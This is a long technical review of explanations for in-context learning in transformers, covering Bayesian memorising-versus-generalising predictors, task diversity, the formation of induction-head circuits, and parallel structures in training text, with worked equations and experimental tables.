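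The generalising predictor starts by treating every proportion of red, from none to all, as equally likely. The best prediction is then the number of reds plus one, divided by the number of draws plus two, which gives 3/5 = 0.60.

If the sequence did come from a training urn, 0.82 is exactly right. But suppose it comes from a new urn with 60% red balls, and the draws match that proportion:

| Draws so far | Memorising predictor: next is red | Generalising predictor: next is red |
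|---|---|---|
| 2 red, 1 blue | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| 6 red, 4 blue | 0.89 | 0.58 |
| 60 red, 40 blue | 0.90 | 0.60 |

With more draws, the memorising predictor assigns more probability to the wrong urn. Its loss settles at about 0.98 nats per draw, worse than the 0.69 it would get by always predicting 50%. The generalising predictor's loss approaches 0.67, the lowest possible for this urn.

The name "memorising" can mislead, because this predictor also does in-context learning when it uses the prompt to identify the urn. Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, call it "specialised" instead, because it stores the urns themselves and none of the training sequences. The memorising predictor ignores the examples only in Wurgaft and colleagues' classification setting, where items keep fixed labels as in the Omniglot experiments. There it amounts to in-weights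 learning.

### A formula for which predictor wins

Wurgaft and colleagues trained small transformers on urn, linear regression and classification problems, with between 4 and 4,096 tasks. After a short initial phase, the networks' predictions in all three settings were close to those of the memorising predictor or the generalising predictor, or fell between the two. More tasks moved a network towards the generalising predictor. With an intermediate number of tasks, longer training moved it back towards the memorising one, as earlier researchers had already observed.

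They describe the network as a blend of the two predictors, $M$ and $G$:

$$\text{prediction} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\eta}}\; M + \frac{1}{1+e^{\eta}}\; G$$

When $\eta$ is zero the weights are equal, and the prediction for the urn above is halfway between 0.82 and 0.60, or 0.71. When $\eta$ is large and positive the network memorises, and when it is large and negative it generalises. The quantity $\eta$ is the log-odds of the two predictors, meaning the logarithm of the ratio of their weights. After $N$ training steps on $D$ tasks it is

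$$\eta(N, D) = \gamma\, N^{1-\alpha}\, \Delta L(D) \;-\; \Delta K(D)^{\beta}$$

The formula comes from applying Bayes' rule to training. The odds on a hypothesis after seeing data depend on how well it explained the data and how plausible it was beforehand.

The first term measures the evidence for memorising. $\Delta L(D)$ is the amount by which the memorising predictor's average loss on the training tasks is lower than the generalising predictor's. An ideal learner would add up this advantage in full for every training sequence. Networks learn less efficiently, and their loss usually falls as a power of the training time, in proportion to $1/N^{\alpha}$. The sum over $N$ steps therefore grows as $N^{1-\alpha}$, so if $\alpha$ is 0.5, four times the training gives only twice the evidence.

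The second term is a penalty for complexity. Wurgaft and colleagues assume that networks are biased towards simple solutions, and give a predictor of complexity $K$ a starting probability proportional to $2^{-K^{\beta}}$. The expression $\Delta K(D)^{\beta}$ is shorthand for $\ln 2 \,(K_M^{\beta} - K_G^{\beta})$, where $K_M$ and $K_G$ are the complexities of the memorising and generalising predictors. In principle, complexity is the length of the shortest program that implements the predictor. No procedure can compute that length in general, so they wrote a program for each predictor, compressed it along with any data it needs, and used the compressed size. The memorising program grows with $D$ because it has to include a table of all $D$ urns, while the generalising program only has to count balls.

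Early in training, the complexity term dominates and the network generalises. The evidence for memorising then builds up until the two terms are equal, at

$$N^*(D) = \left(\frac{\ln 2\,(K_M^{\beta} - K_G^{\beta})}{\gamma\,\Delta L(D)}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

After this crossover the network mostly memorises. Adding tasks delays the crossover in two ways. It lengthens the table, and it shrinks the loss advantage, since a larger pool of tasks more closely resembles the distribution it came from. The exponent magnifies both effects. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, and extra tasks double the complexity term and halve the loss advantage, the ratio in the brackets rises fourfold and the crossover takes sixteen times as long. This account does not require a true threshold of diversity, because above some number of tasks the crossover lies beyond the end of any run that researchers can afford.

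Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, independently arrived at a similar trade-off between loss and complexity. They measured complexity in the trained network instead of compressing a program. This avoids assuming that a short Python program is also simple for a transformer, but the method can't give an ideal predictor's complexity in advance, so they make no comparable numerical predictions.

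### How well the formula fits

Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the three free parameters, $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$, to the networks' outputs on 80% of the combinations of $N$ and $D$ and kept the rest for testing. They repeated this for 72 variations in setting, network width, context length and task size, each covering 11 training runs.

| Setting | Match with the network's predictions | Correlation of predicted and measured closeness to memorising |
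|---|---|---|
| Urns | 0.97 (rank correlation) | 0.99 |
| Linear regression | 0.97 ($R^2$) | 0.99 |
| Classification | 0.92 (agreement) | 0.98 |

These are very good fits for a formula with three parameters, and removing any of the parameters made them worse. Without $\alpha$, for example, the formula predicts that networks memorise much too early.

The forecast of $N^*(D)$ is a harder test because it concerns when the crossover happens. Wurgaft and colleagues trained networks on 256 urns for 2 million steps and on 512 urns for 10 million. The time to the crossover grew faster than the number of urns, as predicted, but the last two points deviated from the curve because the networks approached memorising more slowly than the formula allows. Seeing this also required a gradually falling learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights), because at a constant rate some networks stopped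 partway between the two predictors. In regression, lengthening the warm-up at the start of training from 500 steps to 5,000 undid the benefit of the falling rate.

The complexity measure is the weakest part of this account. In three of the classification variations, the memorising and generalising programs compressed to about the same size for small $D$, yet the networks clearly learned to memorise a few items much more easily than to copy from the context. Wurgaft and colleagues got a good fit for these variations only after multiplying the generalising program's size by five, a factor they chose by hand.

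The paper fits the formula to sequences from the training tasks and leaves new tasks for later work. In the formula, the weight on each predictor depends only on training and does not change as the prompt grows. After 60 red and 40 blue balls, the draws favour the generalising predictor over the two-urn memorising one by several trillion to one. A fully Bayesian learner would drop the memorising predictor at that point, but the formula would leave its weight unchanged.

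### Whether the general solution is "non-Bayesian"

Xie and colleagues described in-context learning as Bayesian inference over the topics in the training text. Raventós and colleagues put "non-Bayesian" in their title because their networks did not fit this description. A Bayesian predictor with knowledge of the training distribution would use the pool estimate. Above the threshold, the transformers did not, and their training loss was higher than the pool estimate would have given. *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism* (2023) likewise reports that transformers mostly mimic Bayesian predictors but seem to depart from them when they generalise to new tasks.

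Wurgaft and colleagues argue that whether in-context learning is Bayesian depends on the assumptions. Ridge regression is the Bayesian solution if tasks are assumed to come from the whole Gaussian. A learner that initially favours simple predictors and uses only part of the evidence in each sequence can also rationally settle on ridge, even though another predictor has a lower training loss. They cautiously conclude that in-context learning is approximately Bayesian under those constraints.

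Much of this disagreement is about which prior is meant, and each side could accept the other's calculations. However, Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the strength of the simplicity bias to the networks' behaviour, so calling the result optimal explains less than it would if they had derived the bias from something else.

The two groups disagree about whether a network above the threshold would ever return to memorising. Raventós and colleagues thought it would not, and they found the threshold unchanged when they trained small networks for four times as long. Wurgaft and colleagues point out that the earlier work tracked only the distance to ridge regression. In their own runs with 256 and 512 tasks, the networks moved closer to both ridge regression and the memorising predictor, but approached the memorising predictor faster. A shrinking distance to ridge regression therefore does not prove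 that the general solution will last. However, those networks had not returned to memorising by the end of training, so the claim that they eventually would is an extrapolation.

Cagnetta and Christensen offer a more principled reason to expect it, derived for the urn setting with no fitted parameters. A learner has to estimate about $D \times K$ values to memorise $D$ urns with $K$ colours, but about $K^2$ to learn the general counting rule, whatever $D$ is. With 512 urns and 32 colours, that is 16,384 values for memorising and 1,024 for the general rule. The estimation error is roughly the number of values divided by twice the number of training tokens. The general rule therefore becomes usable first, and memorising takes over once the training tokens well exceed $D \times K$. One-layer transformers followed both predictions closely. In this setting, a learner with enough data and capacity,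 and nothing to restrain it, will inevitably go back to memorising.

The studies differ on how quickly the delay grows with the number of tasks, $D$. For Cagnetta and Christensen, the data needed under well-tuned training is proportional to $D$. For Wurgaft and colleagues, the step at which a run is halfway to memorising grows faster than $D$. In Raventós and colleagues' small networks, the step at which a run comes closest to ridge grew only as about $D^{0.47}$ below the threshold. These are different measures, but extrapolating from them to a language model would still give very different answers.

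### Whether the number of tasks is what matters

In most of these experiments, raising $D$ also changes other things, such as how much training each task gets when the total is fixed. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) held the amount of training per task constant, and the networks kept retrieving known tasks at every number of tasks tested, up to 256. This suggests that the shortage of data per task drives the change from retrieval to a general solution. It doesn't overturn the regression result, where more data per task favoured the general solution only at far larger numbers of tasks.

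Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, go further and argue that the number of training tasks matters only through its effect on how those tasks are distributed. They trained a simple network with fixed internal features on four regression tasks, each defined by three hidden numbers and chosen so that their average was zero and their spread was equal in all directions. The network learned to solve new tasks almost perfectly and had still not memorised the original four after a billion training sequences.

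They also trained 12-layer transformers on three pools of 256 regression tasks. The pools had the same average and spread but differed in kurtosis, which here measures how far a pool's distribution is from a bell curve. All the networks first approached ridge regression. Those trained on an ordinary random pool switched to memorising first, those trained on a pool with 30% of the usual kurtosis switched later, and those trained on a pool with none kept generalising until training ended. On this account, a large random pool helps networks generalise because it is closer to a bell curve.

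Turnbull and Simon's explanation changes what "cheaper" means. The memorising predictor can be written as a sum of terms, from simple to complicated. The first terms depend only on the average and spread of the tasks, and by themselves they come close to ridge regression. The later terms encode details specific to the pool of tasks. A network that learns simple terms first will therefore pass through the general solution on its way to memorising. The general rule would then be a partly learned version of the memorising one rather than a separate rule competing with it. They derived this for linear regression with Gaussian inputs and leave language to future work.

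Diversity can also mean how much of the space of tasks the training pool covers. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) varied this coverage and found a similar switch from a specialised solution to a general one. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) considers mixtures of different kinds of problem, such as linear and quadratic regression. These mixtures shorten the initial stretch of training in which a network makes no progress. So researchers who say that diverse data helps may mean different properties of the data.

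### Applying the view to language

In the toy settings, the experimenter makes the list of tasks, but nobody has such a list for a web page. A news report might involve recalling a name, converting a currency, and continuing a quotation in the speaker's style, and it isn't clear whether converting dollars to euros and dollars to yen would count as one task or two. Raventós and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty. $D$ is undefined without a list, and there is no generalising predictor to compare with a model unless the tasks come from a known distribution. The loss advantage and the complexity term then can't be computed either, so the formula that fits the urns so well can't be applied to web pages.

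Tasks in the toy pools are also usually equally common. If task frequencies in text are as skewed as word frequencies, the finding about data per task suggests that a model could memorise the common tasks and use a general rule for the rest. This is a conjecture, but it would fit the coexistence of memory and in-context learning that Chan and colleagues found under a Zipfian distribution. A single value of $D$ would not describe such a mixture.

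The formula also allows only two strategies, and even a slightly richer toy problem has more. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) uses sequences in which each token depends on the one before, and compares four ideal predictors. Two of them know the training tasks and two don't. Within each pair, one uses only overall token frequencies and the other uses the transitions between tokens. Wurgaft and colleagues expect that extending their framework to such cases would be straightforward. Language models would be harder to cover. In the made-up-word test, about a third of the models copied an ending from the most similar demonstration, a shortcut that is neither of the formula's two strategies.

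One consequence of the Bayesian account can be tested on language models without a list of tasks. Suppose a model reads a series of coin flips whose order carries no information, then continues the series with its own guesses. If the model is a consistent Bayesian, these guesses give it no new information, so its predicted probability of heads should not drift on average. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) found that language models passed such tests over short continuations but drifted over longer ones. This counts against the strict claim that they do Bayesian inference in context. It counts less against Wurgaft and colleagues' account, because a blend of two Bayesian predictors with fixed weights would also drift somewhat.

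The view's most awkward prediction is that larger networks should memorise more. In Wurgaft and colleagues' experiments, wider networks did memorise more, and the fitted penalty on complexity fell steadily with width. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* found the same pattern: the number of tasks at which networks switched to the general mode rose from about 32 to nearly 400 as they became 16 times wider. In Raventós and colleagues' regression problems, extra capacity raised the number of tasks needed for the switch in small networks, but extra width made no difference in larger ones. Yet GPT-3's few-shot performance improved with size, and faster than its performance without examples.

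The two findings can both be true. The toy results concern which strategy a network uses, and they compare networks trained on the same tasks for the same time. Few-shot accuracy measures only how often a model is right. A large language model that had stored more tasks and was better at recognising them from demonstrations would score higher on most tests while relying more on the memorising predictor. To distinguish this from a general ability to infer new tasks, researchers would need tasks that were certainly absent from the training text.

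## The view that a matching-and-copying circuit is the source

Burstiness and task diversity are properties of the training data, so they don't explain how the network uses earlier parts of the prompt. Researchers understand one mechanism for this in detail, the circuit built around induction heads. Olsson and colleagues proposed that this circuit and looser versions of it might account for most in-context learning in large language models.

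### One repeated name, step by step

Suppose a news story contains the words below, and treat each word as one token.

```
Ingrid Halvorsen spoke first , then Ingrid
```

A model with the circuit predicts "Halvorsen" next. Reddy (2024), in *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, divides the work into four operations:

1. In an early layer, a head at "Halvorsen" attends to the position just before it. This is a previous-token head. It goes by position alone, so the words themselves don't matter.
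2. The head adds a representation of "Ingrid" to the list of numbers at "Halvorsen". It writes to a separate part of the list, so this position now holds both its own token and the one before.
3. In a later layer, a second head at the final "Ingrid" compares its own token with the previous token stored at each earlier position. The match is at "Halvorsen".
4. The second head copies the identity of "Halvorsen" to the final position, which raises the predicted probability of "Halvorsen".

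The head in steps 3 and 4 is the induction head, and the two heads together form the induction circuit. The circuit works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training, so it isn't a stored table of token pairs.

The circuit normally needs two layers because an attention score depends only on the information at the two positions. At the start, "Halvorsen" and the second "Ingrid" have nothing in common that a single head could use to connect them. An earlier layer must first place information about "Ingrid" at "Halvorsen". A one-layer model would need to be exponentially wider to do the same task. Olsson and colleagues also saw signs in GPT-2 of a different route, also requiring two layers, in which an earlier head finds the first "Ingrid" and passes on its position, and a later head attends to the position after it.

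To find induction heads in a trained model, researchers give it a random sequence of $n$ tokens twice in a row and compute each head's prefix-matching score:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=n+1}^{2n} A(i,\; i-n+1)$$

Here $A(i,j)$ is the share of attention the head at position $i$ gives to position $j$. In the sequence "p q r s p q r s", the fifth token is the second "p", so the head should attend to position 2, just after the first "p". If a head gives 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.8 of its attention to the right places for the last four tokens, its score is 0.8. The tokens are random so that associations learned in training can't help.

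The prefix-matching score measures where a head attends, so copying has to be measured separately. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* found that models became accurate at completing repeated pairs slightly after their prefix-matching scores rose.

Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, tested how completely this description captures the circuit in small two-layer models. Adam Scherlis reports the results in a comment that accompanies Olsson and colleagues' paper. The researchers replaced each head's attention with an idealised version and measured how much of the loss difference from deleting the head this recovered. For the previous-token head, exact attention to the previous token recovered 99%. For the induction head, a simple rule based on exact matches recovered about 65%, and also matching on the last two tokens recovered another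 10%. The extended rule therefore leaves about a quarter of the induction head's effect unexplained.

### The sudden change early in training

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. In models with more than one layer, the token-loss difference and prefix-matching scores jumped at the same time, and the change was large enough to leave a visible bump in the overall loss curve. One-layer models never formed induction heads, and their token-loss difference never grew much.

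The models' predictions changed in the way we would expect from copying. In the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models became much better at predicting the last token of "The Dursleys", a phrase that recurs there. They became worse at predicting the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs". This error is evidence of copying, since a general improvement in using context wouldn't obviously make that name harder to predict.

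Still, two things that happen together need not cause each other. Large models have many heads that could combine in other ways, and some of those combinations might form at the same moment. Olsson and colleagues consider this the most compelling alternative. They tested the connection by changing the architecture so that each head could blend a position's key, the information that other positions match against, with the key before it:

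$$k_j' = s\,k_j + (1-s)\,k_{j-1}$$

Training sets the mixing weight $s$ separately for each head. The mixing does the previous-token head's job without a second layer. One-layer models with this mixing acquired in-context learning, and two-layer models acquired it earlier than usual. So this kind of matching is enough to produce the jump, though larger models might rely on further mechanisms.

The strongest evidence comes from removing heads. In small attention-only models, almost all of the token-loss difference came from induction heads. Removing most other heads increased the difference, probably because the damaged model became worse at ordinary prediction, so copying could help it more.

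Olsson and colleagues did not run these removals on their largest models, where the cost grows faster than model size. They therefore rated their evidence differently for different models:

| Claim about induction heads | Small models, attention only | Small models with feed-forward networks | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
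| They contribute most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The evidence is weakest for the strongest version of the claim, that this circuit produces most in-context learning in large models. A more recent survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), also ties the causal evidence from removing heads to the attention-only model.

Even for the small models, the ratings mostly concern the token-loss difference, so testing whether few-shot accuracy needs these heads would require separate removal experiments. The evidence for these models is also stronger for the moment of the jump than for the end of training, because a model's methods could change while the token-loss difference stays the same.

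### Why the circuit forms abruptly

Neither half of the circuit is much use alone, so training does little to strengthen either at first. Storing "Ingrid" at "Halvorsen" helps only if a later head reads it, and the later head has nothing to match until an earlier one has stored it.

Reddy made this precise with a network of two attention layers, one head in each, followed by a small classifier. The network saw eight item-label pairs and then had to label a ninth item, choosing from 32 labels. Accuracy on new items rose slowly for a long time and then increased sharply. During the slow period, the network learned only to guess one of the eight labels in the context, which raises accuracy from 1 in 32 to 1 in 8.

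Reddy then reduced the problem to three adjustable strengths. The strength $p$ controls how much each label attends to the item before it, $m$ controls how strongly the query matches stored items, and $c$ controls how strongly the classifier turns a retrieved label into a prediction. With $N$ pairs in the context and $L$ possible labels, the loss is

$$\text{loss} = \ln\!\Big(1 + (N-1)\,e^{-z} + (L-N)\,e^{-z'}\Big)$$

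$$z = \frac{e^{y}-1}{e^{y}+2N}\;c, \qquad z' = \frac{e^{y}}{e^{y}+2N}\;c, \qquad y = m\,\frac{e^{p}}{e^{p}+N}$$

The steps are nested, so $p$ affects the loss only through $y$, and $y$ affects it only through $z$ and $z'$. All three strengths start at zero, where the loss is $\ln 32$, or 3.47 nats. Changing $p$ alone doesn't change the loss there, because $m = 0$ keeps $y$ at zero. Neither does changing $m$ alone, because $c = 0$ keeps $z$ and $z'$ at zero.

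At first, only $c$ can reduce the loss, through $z'$, which separates the labels in the context from the other 24. As $c$ grows, the loss falls towards $\ln 8$, or 2.08 nats, the loss from guessing among eight labels. Once $c$ is larger, increasing $m$ also begins to reduce the loss, and once $m$ is larger, so does increasing $p$. Both $m$ and $p$ then rise quickly, and the loss drops almost to zero.

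Reddy tested the formula's prediction for the case where the context always contains every possible label. Then $L = N$, the last term in the loss vanishes, and $c$ has no initial slope, because guessing from the context does not lower the loss. In a minimal version of the network, only two of six runs learned the task from context, while the other four settled on a worse solution. The full network became unreliable too. So learning an easy but inferior way of using the context seems to help the network learn the better one. Reddy suggests that language models might build up more complex in-context abilities in the same way, but did not test this.

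*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* derives a similar sequence from the training process. It proves that training can move the weights of a simplified two-layer transformer in only 19 independent directions, however large the network is. In experiments, three of these directions grew to form an induction head, and training only those three gave nearly the same learning curve, though the model learned slightly faster.

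They also proved that output always appears first, then matching, then attention to the previous token. The first takes time proportional to $N$, the number of pairs in the context, and the other two take time proportional to $N^2$. An untrained attention layer averages over the context, so the correct label makes up only about $1/N$ of what reaches the output. The matching step depends on a first layer that is also untrained, which dilutes the signal by another factor of about $N$. Doubling the number of pairs should therefore make the circuit take about four times as long to form. The timing proof assumes that the weights start at exactly zero, the inputs don't resemble one another, and the answer is always in the last pair.

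Both analyses simplify the network heavily. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) instead reports interventions made during training. The two-layer transformers received two labelled Omniglot characters and then a query, with the labels reshuffled in every sequence. Accuracy stayed at 50% for a while, as the network guessed between the two labels in the context, and then rose abruptly to 99.99%.

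The researchers used a method they call clamping, which fixes part of the computation in its ideal form from the start while the rest learns normally. They found three interacting parts: storing the previous token, matching, and copying the label to the output. The loss fell smoothly when the network had only copying left to learn, and almost as smoothly when it had only matching left. When it had to learn both, the loss still fell suddenly, although learning took about 75,000 training steps instead of 200,000.

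A product of three numbers behaves in much the same way. Suppose training adjusts $a$, $b$ and $c$ so that $abc$ reaches 1, with half the squared error as the loss. If all three are 0.1, the slope for each is about 0.01. At 0.5 each, it is about 0.22, so each number changes over twenty times faster. If $b$ and $c$ are already 1 and $a$ starts at 0.1, the slope for $a$ starts at 0.9, and $a$ approaches its target without a plateau.

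Clamping also shows how the training data can delay the circuit's formation. More kinds of character slowed matching but not copying, while more labels slowed copying but not matching. Singh and colleagues suggest that a larger vocabulary might therefore delay induction heads in language models.

Their networks developed several induction heads. Removing the strongest lowered accuracy by only about 1%, even though that head scored 98% on its own, because the others made up for its absence. Removing heads one at a time can therefore make an important head look dispensable.

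### Predicting the moment on real text

These toy networks all trained on pairs of items and labels. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* asks when the circuit forms in models trained on ordinary text. Its authors trained GPT-2-style models with 50 million to 350 million weights on a billion tokens of web text, and added six Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion. They found that the number of training updates before induction heads begin to form is about

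$$U = \frac{574{,}000}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}$$

where $B$ is the batch size, meaning the number of windows the model processes per update, and $C$ is the number of tokens in each window. Model size made no detectable difference.

For a batch of 16 windows with 1,024 tokens each, the denominator is 2.79 × 73.5, or about 205, so induction heads should begin to form after about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. In three runs with different random starting points, they began to form after about 3,200 updates on average. The table compares all six settings that the researchers repeated this way.

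| Windows per update | Tokens per window | Updates predicted | Updates observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 15,600 | 20,300 |
| 16 | 256 | 6,600 | 6,700 |
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,800 | 3,200 |
| 16 | 2,048 | 1,800 | 2,900 |
| 128 | 1,024 | 1,300 | 970 |
| 512 | 1,024 | 780 | 810 |

The formula's largest error is a factor of 1.6, while the observed times vary 25-fold. That is good for a formula with two inputs, although the researchers fitted it partly to these same settings. They also report a correlation of 0.986 between the predicted and observed numbers of tokens, but it is high partly because both numbers include the known number of tokens per update. A fairer test fits the formula to four fifths of the models and predicts updates for the rest. In that test, the formula explained between 77% and 93% of the variation.

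The formula doesn't hold for every training run. Olsson and colleagues' models processed about a million tokens per update in windows of 8,192 tokens, so the formula predicts that the change would start at roughly 0.4 billion tokens, which is several times too early. Their windows were four times longer than any used to derive the formula, and the researchers raised the learning rate gradually over the first 1.5 billion tokens, which probably delayed the change.

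The toy models can also mislead about the effect of window length. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* predicts that the circuit forms later with a longer context, yet on real text, longer windows made it form earlier. In the toy task, each extra pair is only a distraction. In real text, a longer window also gives the model more tokens per update and more repeated phrases to learn from. The paper that proposed the formula suggests that these benefits may level off in very long windows, after which the difficulty of finding the right token could start to delay the circuit again.

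### How much repetition is enough

Models trained on web text with windows of 16 tokens or fewer formed no induction heads, because over 95% of such short windows contain no repeated pair of tokens. A model can learn the copying rule from short windows if the data contain enough repetition. Tom Lieberum, in another comment on Olsson and colleagues' paper, reports that a model easily learned it from artificial data with a context of four tokens.

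To find out how much repetition the circuit needs, the authors of *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* separated two quantities. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already appeared in the window. Reliability is the share of those repeats that have the same next token as before. For example:

```
Ingrid Halvorsen spoke first , then Ingrid Halvorsen sat down
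```

Two of the ten tokens are repeats, so the frequency is 0.2. The second "Ingrid" has the same next token as the first, but the second "Halvorsen" does not, so the reliability is 0.5.

The researchers generated artificial text from the word-pair statistics of web pages, adjusted both quantities, and trained 60 small models on windows of 64 tokens. Induction heads formed only above a frontier, which they describe as

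$$\text{reliability} = 0.156 \times \text{frequency}^{-0.378}$$

On this line, the best head's predicted prefix-matching score is one half. The line is at a reliability of 0.37 when 10% of tokens are repeats and 0.20 when 50% are. Weaker heads form somewhat below the line.

Reliability matters more than twice as much as frequency. A frequency of 0.1 with a reliability of 0.9 produces as many repeated pairs as a frequency of 0.9 with a reliability of 0.1, since 9% of tokens begin a repeated pair in both. Yet induction heads formed only with the first combination. The reason is probably that copying is right nine times in ten in the first case, so nearly every repeat pushes the weights in the same direction, whereas in the second it is wrong nine times in ten, so a model can do no better than make the earlier continuation slightly more probable.

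However, the frontier doesn't fit real text well in absolute terms. In 64-token windows of the web text used for the main experiments, the average frequency is 0.17 and the average reliability is only 0.07. At that frequency the frontier is at a reliability of 0.30, so the models shouldn't have formed induction heads, but they did. The artificial text may be too even, since every repeated token in it has the same chance of repeating its continuation. In real text, "the" precedes a different word almost every time, while "Ingrid" precedes "Halvorsen" almost every time. A long name also splits into several tokens, which then recur in the same order. If the artificial text is too even, a minority of very reliable repeats could be enough for the circuit to form, even when the average reliability is low. The researchers leave open whether uniform repetition imitates language well.

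A final experiment used artificial languages to test which other properties matter. Some languages had Zipfian word frequencies, and others had flatter ones. Some also had word categories, which are groups of words with similar continuations, like nouns. When both frequency and reliability were 0.9, neither Zipfian frequencies nor word categories mattered, and induction heads formed as long as each word influenced the next. When both were 0.1, no induction heads formed. Zipfian frequencies and word categories mattered only near the frontier, at a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, where induction heads formed only in the language that had both.

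This refines the account that Chan and colleagues drew from experiments with handwritten characters. Reliable repetition appears to be the main cause of in-context learning, and a long tail of rare words helps when repetition alone is barely enough to produce it.

### From copying tokens to following a pattern

Literal copying can't solve many few-shot prompts. Given the antonym prompt "hot: cold, tall: short, fast:", an induction head that matches exact tokens would match the last colon with the earlier ones and promote "cold" or "short".

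Olsson and colleagues argue that the same heads can also match tokens that are only similar, and promote something similar to what followed. In their model with 13 billion weights, a head with a prefix-matching score of 0.85 also helped to translate between English, French and German. It attended to the word in the earlier sentence whose translation should come next. Another head, with a score of 0.94, followed an invented rule that labelled each line by the kinds of word in it, such as a month followed by an animal. On similar problems, it gave about 65% of its attention to earlier lines of the right kind.

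A translation head could work without a new mechanism. If earlier layers give "dog" and "chien" similar representations, a head that matches and copies representations will connect them just as it connects two identical tokens. But Olsson and colleagues could not trace such a circuit in a large model, and they chose these heads as examples, so we can't tell from them how much of few-shot learning works this way. The translation head often attended to the right word without directly raising the probability of its translation, which suggests that later layers help produce the translation.

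The circuit explains well when and why models trained on text begin to copy. It accounts for the early jump in the token-loss difference, the absence of that jump in one-layer models, and its timing, which is about the same in small and large models. Few-shot accuracy rises much later. For the Pythia models, which process 1,024 windows of 2,048 tokens per update, the formula predicts that induction heads begin to form at about update 390. Yin and Steinhardt saw a long rise in few-shot accuracy from about update 1,000.

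## The view that ordinary text already contains task examples

The copying circuit explains how a model repeats a surname, but not how it answers the antonym prompt. On the fourth view, the explanation lies in the training text. Few documents list inputs with their outputs, but many contain phrases that follow the same template, and an earlier phrase can serve as an example for a later one. Chen and colleagues call such a pair a parallel structure. They argue that training on enough of these pairs is in effect training on few-shot prompts.

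Earlier researchers had looked for the source of in-context learning in larger units of text. In 2022 Shin and colleagues compared whole corpora and, according to Chen and colleagues, found that merging corpora from different domains improved in-context learning. Han and colleagues then searched for individual windows of text that helped. Looking for parallel structures narrows the search to pairs of phrases.

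### A passage about infant mortality

The main example in the paper comes from a report on infant deaths among Palestine refugees in Gaza. It contains the words "mortality rates again in 2015" and, about twenty words later, "Infant mortality in 2013". Chen and colleagues treat a phrase as a pair $(c, x)$, where $x$ is its last token and $c$ is what comes before. Written that way, the two phrases look like a prompt with one demonstration:

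```
mortality rates again in -> 2015
Infant mortality in      -> ?
```

The earlier phrase helps because it ends in a year, so the later one probably does too. As in the antonym prompt, the model has to carry over the kind of answer, because copying "2015" would give the wrong answer.

The same passage contains other pairs. "Among Palestine" and "in Gaza" each combine a preposition with a place in the same region, so connecting them takes some knowledge of geography. "We will estimate" and "it can be" share a grammatical pattern. Elsewhere in the training text, the researchers found line breaks followed by a year, and basketball players followed by their positions. If each kind of pair counts as a task, ordinary text contains many tasks, which would connect this view to the one about task diversity.

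Formally, two phrases in the same context window form a parallel structure if both come from the same distribution over $(c, x)$. This definition is loose because almost any two phrases have something in common, so in practice the detection method determines which pairs count.

### Scoring a pair of phrases

The method relies on the idea that if two phrases are examples of the same task, training on one should improve predictions of the other. Chen and colleagues take a trained model with weights $w$ and adjust it by one small training step on the earlier phrase $(c_f, x_f)$:

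$$w_f = w + \eta\, \nabla_w \log P_w(x_f \mid c_f)$$

Here $\eta$ is the size of the step. The score is the resulting change in the log-probability of the later phrase $(c_l, x_l)$:

$$\alpha = \log P_{w_f}(x_l \mid c_l) - \log P_w(x_l \mid c_l)$$

Suppose the model gives "2013" a 2.0% probability of following "Infant mortality in", and the training step on the earlier phrase raises this to 2.2%. The score is then ln(2.2/2.0), or about 0.095. A pair with nothing in common would score close to zero.

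For a small step, the score is approximately

$$\alpha \approx \eta\; \nabla_w \log P_w(x_l \mid c_l) \cdot \nabla_w \log P_w(x_f \mid c_f)$$

so it is high when both phrases would push the weights in the same direction. Han and colleagues chose their helpful windows with a similar comparison.

When the model predicts the later phrase, it has at most 12 tokens of context, which normally leaves out the earlier phrase. Any improvement therefore has to come from the changed weights. The score measures whether a model learns similar things from two phrases, not whether it would use one to predict the other in context.

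Scoring every pair would have taken too much computation, so the researchers trained on 128 earlier phrases at a time. This identifies a stretch of text that helps with the later phrase, but not which phrase in it is responsible. On 10,000 sample windows, the scores had a correlation of 0.71 with scores from training on each phrase separately.

### Replacing the tokens that complete a pattern

To test whether in-context learning depends on parallel structures, Chen and colleagues removed the highest-scoring ones from the training text by replacing the last token of each later phrase with a random token from the vocabulary. "Infant mortality in 2013", for example, might become "Infant mortality in sandwich". They then continued training four GPT-2 models, with 117 million to 1.6 billion weights, on the altered text. For comparison, they trained the same models on clean text and on text with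 the same number of random replacements in random places.

The tests were nine simple tasks, each with 64 to 128 examples in the prompt. Four involved language, such as turning "fly" into "flew", and five involved symbols, such as copying a sequence or giving its last token. The researchers report accuracy in percentage points above chance. Replacing tokens in parallel structures cut this figure by 51% in relative terms, averaged over the four models, while random replacement cut it by 2%. The table gives the results for the three larger models.

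| Model | Clean text | Random tokens replaced | Parallel structures replaced | Other long-range dependencies replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 345 million weights | 34.8 | 34.9 | 16.7 | 28.1 |
| 744 million | 38.6 | 42.6 | 24.3 | 37.6 |
| 1.6 billion | 38.7 | 41.2 | 24.0 | 37.6 |

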